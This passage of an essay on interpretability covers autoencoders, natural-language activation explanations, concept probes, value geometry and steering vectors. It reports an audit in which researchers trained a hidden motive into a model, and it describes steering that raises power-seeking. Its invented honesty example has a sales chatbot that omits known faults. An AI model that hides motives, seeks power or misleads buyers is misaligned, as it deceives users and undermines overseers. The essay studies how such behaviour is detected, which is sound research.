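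Fel and colleagues began with the usual linear approach, a sparse autoencoder. It had 32,000 directions, and each image patch used eight of them. The autoencoder explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations, a fairly good fit. But the directions were further from perpendicular than the linear hypothesis predicts. The patches of a single picture also formed a connected set with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed information about position. A sum of convex regions could produce these patterns, but so could other arrangements.

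Even if the proposal is right, splitting a sum back into its parts may be impossible. If animals ranged from 0 to 4 and colours from 0 to 3 along the same line, a total of 5 could be 4 + 1 or 2 + 3. An analyst would need to know that the regions lay in different directions, or have some other way to separate the animal value from the colour value.

### Translating activations into ordinary text

A written description doesn't require human concepts to form a space. English can distinguish the grey of hair from the grey of storm clouds, and a red square beside a blue circle from a blue square beside a red circle. A writer can also use several words to describe something that has no name. The method assumes that the system producing the description uses words with the same meanings the reader gives them.

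*LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using activations paired with questions and answers. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), learn from activations without labelled answers. They use two modified copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and the other estimates the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate as close as possible to the original.

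Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that, for three Claude models, the second copy could use the descriptions to recover roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Recovering activations doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the developers first trained the model that writes them on summaries of the preceding text, and then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

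Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Auditors with text explanations succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had created the motive, but auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The method takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. Anthropic has used it to audit two Claude models before release, but looks for recurring themes in the explanations instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods.

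Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so tools that inspect activations directly have become more urgent.

### How to check a text explanation

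Errors about the input are the easiest to catch. One explanation referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increases the number of unsupported details. They reduced this increase by rewarding descriptions for distinguishing whole distributions of possible activations rather than for rebuilding one activation.

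Šekrst and Geld explain why a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is true. A description of an activation might mention words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model has decided to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the claim about the decision could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this argument with data from 40 conversations. A monitoring model scored the true account of an activation against eight other accounts. The true account scored better in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. It scored better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent accounts that contained one, two or four false claims, where chance is 50%.

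Researchers can also reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model judge the explanations during the last 50 rounds of training, which made the explanations substantially more accurate about the text. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague. This method improves only the claims that the judge can verify.

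Another check is whether an explanation contains anything the model's input doesn't already reveal. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, the system writing the explanations could have done as well from the input alone. Bazzani and Mossing found a case where explanations did help. They asked the model Qwen3-8B for the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so what counts as hidden information depends on the reader.

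Researchers can also test explanations by putting known information into a model. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations and checked whether the explanations mentioned those concepts. They ran a similar test on models trained to keep a word secret. Explanations improved on both tests for most of training, but they got worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used in mathematics problems, even as reconstruction improved. An analyst therefore can't use the reconstruction score to decide when to stop training.

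The strongest check is to change the model's state and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. An explanation of Claude's activation partway through a couplet indicated that Claude planned to end the line with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect the state to the output, but note that the results don't show whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain word.

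### Concepts defined by examples

Tim Räz raised a problem in 2023 that more flexible maps don't solve. Methods such as TCAV require users to specify a concept through examples, but the examples don't determine what the concept means. Suppose an analyst collects 30 photos of zebras, tigers and striped shirts. The photos may all show stripes, but they may also all show high contrast or repeated edges. A probe could learn any of these features, and the label "striped" would fit its results on similar photos equally well whichever one it learned. Goodman's "grue" raises the same difficulty, because every green thing examined before the chosen date is also grue.

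A flexible map makes this worse because more boundaries fit the same photos. Restricting the map to flat boundaries or compact regions narrows the choice, much as convexity is supposed to help a child learn a word from a few examples. But the restriction applies to the network's space, so the simplest boundary there may not be the one a person would draw.

Räz suggests combining several methods and using artificial data. An analyst could draw faint stripes, curved stripes and high-contrast dots on the same backgrounds, so that stripes no longer correlate with high contrast. Appapogu and colleagues ran a related check by withholding a whole category, such as reptiles, while building the representation of "animal". If the representation then never produces a reptile, the examples defined a narrower concept than the analyst intended.

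Text explanations don't need a set of examples, but the reader has to work out what their words cover. If an explanation includes the word "stripes", the reader still has to find out whether the same word would appear for dots, faint stripes or a barcode.

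## Reading a model's values from its internal state

If a probe for "striped" actually tracks high contrast, anyone can notice by looking at the photos. A mistake in a probe for "honest" or "fair" is harder to spot, because people disagree about what those words cover. Researchers have nonetheless used linear methods to look for truthfulness, political leanings and value systems inside language models.

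### Representing, using and holding a value

Three questions about a value such as honesty are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model represents the concept, so that its activations distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The second is whether that representation affects what the model writes. The third is whether the model holds the value, meaning that it tends to be honest across many situations, including those where a lie would help it complete its task.

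A con artist can tell an honest offer from a dishonest one, and a language model that writes convincing villains likewise needs some representation of dishonesty. A linear probe can show whether the model has such a representation, at least for the kinds of text the probe has been tested on. Showing that the representation affects the output requires an intervention, such as adding the corresponding direction to the activations or removing it.

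A single reading of a model's internal state can't establish that the model holds a value, because holding a value is a pattern across many choices. But if a direction predicted which conversations would contain a lie, and removing it changed how often the model lied, that direction would help explain the model's honesty or dishonesty. Most of the evidence would still come from the conversations.

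*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) works from a model's survey answers instead of its activations. It uses fixed weights to combine the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer on 242 items into a score for each of ten human values. The scores can be used to compare models with people. But a model that rates honesty highly in a survey may still mislead someone who asks it for advice.

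### The circle of human values

The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory, which arranges them in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values have compatible aims, and values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing power over others, for example, tends to get in the way of caring for them. Schwartz also put the values into four groups, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. A later version of the theory has 19 values.

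Psychologists usually test the circle by asking people how important each value is to them, or how much they resemble a person who holds it. Two values are close together if people who care about one also tend to care about the other. Schwartz has cited findings from 82 countries to support the theory.

Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) tested the circle more strictly in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*. They collected 318 tables of correlations between the ten values, from 251,239 people in 65 countries, and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. Three clusters fitted the circle well, and two clearly failed to, with openness and self-enhancement on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. The clusters didn't correspond neatly to cultures, and the questionnaire used and the participants' ages seemed to matter too.

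Values on opposite sides of the circle were also less opposed than their positions imply. In the three clusters that fitted well, the lowest correlations between these values were −0.20, −0.11 and 0.04. Some people agree with almost everything on a questionnaire, which raises all the correlations and may hide some of the conflict. Steinmetz and colleagues also warn that multidimensional scaling, the usual way to draw the circle, is biased towards producing circles.

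Other studies have found distortions. Strack and Dobewall, in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 samples from 33 countries and concluded that the structure in the less developed ones is an ellipse. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 12 of the 19 values fell where the theory predicts, even though the researchers had started the computer's search from the predicted circle, which should have favoured the theory. *Relations between higher order basic values* calls the circle robust across cultures but notes that few researchers have studied how the correlations between values differ from country to country. The evidence supports the rough order of the values well, but it doesn't establish the angle between any two of them.

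### What a circle implies for separate directions

Many linear readings give each value its own direction and report the scores as if they were independent. If the values lay on a perfect circle, the scores would not be independent, because two coordinates would determine all ten. With the values evenly spaced, neighbours would be 36 degrees apart, and an activation pointing exactly at self-direction would score 1 for self-direction, 0.81 for each of its neighbours (stimulation and universalism) and −1 for security. An analyst who counted high scores for self-direction, stimulation and universalism as three findings would be counting much the same evidence three times.

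A circle also can't represent a conflict between opposed values. Suppose a text in favour of freedom is at (1, 0), and a text in favour of security is at (−1, 0). A text that gives equal weight to both would be at (0, 0). A soup recipe would also be there, because it expresses neither value. If freedom and security had separate axes, the balanced text could be at (1, 1) and the recipe at (0, 0).

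*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) describes a method for software that detects values in text. The method uses distances around Schwartz's circle to penalise predictions that combine opposed values, but does not forbid them, because real texts can express tension or compromise.

Part of the difficulty is that the circle mainly describes priorities. People who care most about security tend to care less about self-direction, but the two often come up in the same debates, such as those over surveillance. Researchers have also found the circular order when they asked people how similar values are, so it may apply to meanings as well. Even so, whether opposed values should have opposite vectors depends on whether a vector represents a text's topic or its position.

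### Schwartz's values in activations

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) compared the vectors for the ten values inside a language model. Values in the same larger group had similar vectors, as the theory predicts. But some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, also had similar vectors. The paper concludes that some of the model's understanding of values conflicts with people's.

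That conclusion seems premature. Texts about security and self-direction may share a subject, as in the surveillance example. The vectors for all ten values may also share a component, because texts that express any value differ from texts that express none. For example, two opposed values could have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8, which makes them look similar, but subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

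In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average in this way before looking for the circle. They used a 20-value version of the theory and about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer. They computed steering vectors for each value by several methods, then compared the cosine between every pair of vectors with the cosine the theory predicts when the values are spaced 18 degrees apart.

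The result depended on the method used to make the vectors. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before any training to follow instructions, the rank correlation with the theory was 0.27 to 0.51 for four methods that use differences between activations, including 0.46 for the simple difference of means. For three methods that search for whatever vector best produces the desired answers, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.12 and not statistically significant, although their vectors steered the model about as well. A vector can therefore make a model choose benevolent answers without being related to other vectors in the way that benevolence is related to other human values.

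The best correlation, 0.51, leaves about three-quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, also overstates the certainty, because the 190 pairs come from only 20 vectors and so aren't independent. Many of the texts also express several values at once, and if neighbouring values often share texts, their vectors will be similar for that reason alone. When Abootorabi and colleagues prioritised texts with a single label, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained.

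The circle was fainter in the instruction-tuned version of the model, where the same four methods gave correlations of 0.20 to 0.33. This matters because most people use instruction-tuned models. Larger models within a family matched the theory better, but a more capable model did not always match it better than one from another family. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models, scored 0.38, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41.

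Vectors that matched the circle also had more orderly side effects. Steering towards one value tended to raise the model's accuracy on compatible values and lower it on opposed ones, after the researchers adjusted for some values being easier to steer than others. This is the best reason to care about the geometry, because an analyst who wants to make a model more benevolent needs to know what else will change.

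In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked whether a value has the same vector when a model expresses it spontaneously as when a prompt asks for it. They had models answer more than 26,000 real user queries, each with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. Another model judged whether each response expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers took the difference of means between responses that expressed it and responses that didn't.

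The spontaneous and prompted vectors for each value overlapped only partly. The part they shared reproduced the circle fairly well at the level of Schwartz's four groups (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7), but the difference between them did not. Adding the spontaneous vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its scores on Schwartz's own questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and adding the prompted vectors raised them by 2.44. Removing from each vector the part that lay along the other reduced these increases to 0.23 and 1.31. The prompted vectors therefore contain something extra that affects the answers but has less to do with the value. An analyst who builds a "benevolence" direction from a model playing a benevolent character may partly be measuring how the model follows instructions.

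### Moral principles as regions

Schwartz's values are broad aims, whereas principles such as fairness apply to particular cases. In a 2017 book, the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed that moral principles are regions in a conceptual space. Each point is a case, and distance measures how much two cases differ morally. A new case falls under the principle whose typical case it most resembles. Peterson used five principles from the ethics of technology: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness.

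Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that people may not mean the same thing by "morally similar". If one person compares two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be and another by how fair they are, averaging their ratings makes little sense.

Peterson and Steven Verheyen tested this with 475 engineering students at one American university, 392 of whom passed the checks for attention and effort. The researchers wrote ten cases, two for each principle. Each student rated the similarity of all 45 pairs of cases and chose a principle for each case. In a three-dimensional space built from the average ratings, the two cases for each principle lay close together. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped.

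The average ratings were stable, with a reliability of 0.99, but individual students did not agree closely. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other, and only 9% of students chose the intended principle for all ten cases. When the researchers kept just one case for each principle, most of the spaces had no more structure than shuffled data, so most of the structure came from pairs of cases about the same principle. This is some evidence that moral principles form regions, but very little evidence about the distances between principles, such as how far fairness is from autonomy.

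### Disagreement over what a value covers

Some people count an offensive joke as harm, while others reserve the word for injury or loss. Similarly, people call both equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute) "fair", but the revised version of moral foundations theory, another account of human values that Abootorabi and colleagues used, separates the two.

A concept direction can fail to show that people disagree about the concept. Suppose a model represents an equal split of a bonus at (1, 0) and a split according to work done at (0, 1). Of 100 people, 60 call only the equal split fair, and 40 call only the other one fair. The average position of the splits labelled "fair" is then (0.6, 0.4), and the average for "unfair" is (0.4, 0.6). The concept direction is the difference between these averages, (0.2, −0.2). If all 100 people had agreed with the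 majority, the difference would have been (1, −1), which points the same way. Analysts commonly scale the vector to length 1, which makes the two results identical and removes any sign that 40 people disagreed.

Terms for political identities may be even more contested. In *Conceptual Spaces for Conceptual Engineering?*, Bendifallah, Abbou and colleagues (2023) studied words such as "queer", "materialist" and "intersectional" among French feminists. One interviewee who moved in self-described queer circles was unsure exactly what the word covered. Another recalled a dispute over whether an association could call itself intersectional if some of its members were not of African descent. The researchers used categorisation data from 81 feminists to build a conceptual space for these terms. They present the resulting concepts as a compromise that departs as little as possible, on average, from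 current use. That is a reasonable aim for clarifying a debate, but a probe built on such a compromise might not detect what a particular speaker means.

### Directions for truth, refusal, politics and character

Lee and colleagues list many traits for which researchers have reported linear directions. These include truthfulness and honesty in three sizes of LLaMA2, liberal and conservative perspectives in three models with about 7 billion parameters, and refusal, sycophancy, persuasion and pessimism in two other models. They caution that evidence for one feature doesn't transfer to another, even if both have the same name. For example, one study of "gender" looked at pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at bias in sentences about nurses.

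An analyst could easily confuse representing a political view with holding it. Junsol Kim and others had models write in the voices of American politicians and used the models' activations to predict how liberal or conservative each politician was. A model needs this information to imitate both sides, so a high score for "conservative" may mean only that the model is writing as a conservative.

In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and others found several directions that can each control whether a model refuses a request, where earlier work had focused on a single one. Some of these directions form cones, in which any mixture with positive weights also controls refusal. Removing or reading only one direction may therefore miss part of what makes a model refuse.

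Some value directions predict behaviour beyond the texts that produced them. Han and colleagues tested their directions on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures how often a player seeks power or breaks ethical rules. Steering the model towards power increased both, and steering it towards benevolence reduced both. The benevolence directions were also closer than the power directions to those other researchers had extracted for altruism and forgiveness. Directions built from English text changed questionnaire answers in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. These results are good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but they don't show which values the unsteered model holds, because the researchers added the directions themselves.

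### Unreliable vectors and curved paths

Steering works well for some traits and badly for others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about personality and behaviour. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a trait and answers that didn't. Even where steering worked on average, it sometimes had no effect or the opposite effect on individual questions.

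Steering was more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make the vector pointed in similar directions. If two differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are 0.32, so the vector describes neither difference well. Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were better separated along the vector. An analyst can check both properties before steering.

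Braun suggests that unreliable vectors are linear approximations to traits that the model represents nonlinearly. This is plausible, but differences could also scatter because a dataset mixes several traits under one name. Braun also found that different styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works isn't necessarily the only direction for a trait.

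In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried curved paths instead. Their method maps each activation to new coordinates using a polynomial of degree two or three, takes a straight step in those coordinates, and converts the result back into an activation, so the path in the original space can bend. In two small models, the method consistently outperformed a linear one on traits that included power-seeking.

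Raval and colleagues also tried to measure how curved the activations are for four traits, including power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They trained networks to compress the activations into fewer coordinates, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. The ratios differed between traits and were often well above 1, which the researchers take as evidence against linearity. But the first distance is measured in activation space and the second in the compressed space. If converting the compressed points back into activations doubled every length, the ratio would be 2 even on a flat surface. The steering results are therefore better evidence for curvature than the ratios are.

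### An honesty direction from labels to verdict

The following example and its scores are invented. An analyst who wants to monitor a chatbot's honesty collects 500 true statements, such as "Paris is in France", and 500 false ones, such as "Paris is in Spain". The analyst labels them "honest" and "dishonest", and builds a probe by subtracting the mean activation for the dishonest set from the mean for the honest set. A score above 0 counts as honest. The probe correctly classifies 97% of new statements of the same kind.

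The analyst then tries it on tactful remarks, fiction and omissions, and asks 100 people whether each speaker is being dishonest.

| Statement | Probe score | People who call the speaker dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | 4.1 | 1% |
| "Paris is in Spain", from someone who knows better | −3.9 | 96% |
| To a friend: "The second half of your talk was stronger" | 1.2 | 8% |
| To a friend: "The first half of your talk was dreadful" | 4.6 | 7% |
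| In a novel: "The dragon landed on Big Ben" | −4.4 | 2% |
| From a car seller: "The brakes were serviced in March" (they failed last week) | 3.8 | 85% |
| From a car seller: "The brakes were serviced in March. They failed last week." (average of two sentences) | 3.8 | 1% |

The probe's score doesn't rise steadily with honesty for the remarks about the talk. The harsh remark scores almost four times as high as the tactful one, but people consider them about equally honest. Perhaps the score also reflects how definite a claim is. The probe still puts both remarks on the correct side of the threshold, so its only error is in measuring how honest they are.

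Fiction is a counterexample to the assumption that the direction for honesty is the same in every context. A novelist doesn't become more honest by replacing a false sentence with a true one, as a witness would.

The seller's omission contradicts the assumption that concepts combine by addition. Each sentence is true and scores 3.8 by itself, so the average is the same whether or not the seller mentions the failure, even though leaving it out is dishonest. Honesty here depends on how the statement relates to what the seller knows and what the buyer needs to know, and the scores of the separate sentences don't measure that.

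The labels also don't distinguish truth from honesty. Someone who believes the Earth is flat and says so is wrong but honest, because honesty depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's belief. For a yes-or-no question, an answer is dishonest when exactly one of the answer and the belief is "yes". This is the exactly-one pattern again, so a flat boundary can't separate honest from dishonest answers if the only coordinates are the answer and the belief. The example doesn't test whether dissimilarity is a distance, because the analyst never compared how similar two honest statements are.

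Next, the analyst adds the direction to the chatbot's activations. Factual errors fall from 12% of answers to 8%, but when the chatbot works as a sales assistant, it still mentions known faults in half of its replies.

The model represents the difference between true and false factual statements, and this representation can affect its factual answers. It would be fair to call the direction "factual accuracy" but not "honesty", because the probe provides no evidence that the chatbot values honesty. The sales replies suggest that it doesn't do so reliably.

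The model may still have a linear direction for honesty, since it may already combine statement, belief and setting into a suitable coordinate. The analyst might find that direction by retraining the probe on examples from all these settings, labeled for honesty instead of truth. The analyst would then need to test the new probe on settings it had not seen, such as jokes or negotiations.

### Checks that would support a reading

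Linear readings have advantages. A probe needs only one weighted sum for each activation, so a company can run it on every response. It also makes testable predictions, such as the honesty direction's, which failed. Directions for power and benevolence that change how a model plays a game are useful even if they match no one's exact concept of power.

The danger is that a false reading goes unnoticed. If the people who check a high "fairness" score share the labellers' view of fairness, every example they look at will seem to confirm it. Someone with a different view might notice the problem at once, but may never see the examples. Good results on the original labels can't rule out such an error.

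Several checks would help:

1. Hold out whole contexts, not just random examples. A probe trained on factual statements and promises should work on fiction and sales talk before anyone calls it a probe for honesty.
2. Intervene in both directions, by adding the vector and by removing it, and compare the effects with those of random vectors of the same length. Measure other values too. If steering towards honesty also makes a model less kind, the vector may have captured bluntness.
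3. Compare the readings with behaviour where the value has a cost. Han and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict, which tell us more than a questionnaire on which a model can rate everything highly. To find out which values a model holds, researchers would have to run such tests without steering, and with many different instructions.
4. Recruit several groups of labellers who are likely to disagree, and train a separate probe for each. If the probes give similar scores to new cases, the reading doesn't depend much on whose concept it is. If they don't, the analyst should report each group's score instead of an average. In the bonus example, the two groups' directions would be exact opposites.
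5. For claims about how values are related, repeat the comparison with the values in random order around the circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* uses this control for classifying text, along with distances based only on how often labels occur together. If those distances explained a model's vectors as well as Schwartz's circle did, the circle in the activations might come from the labels.
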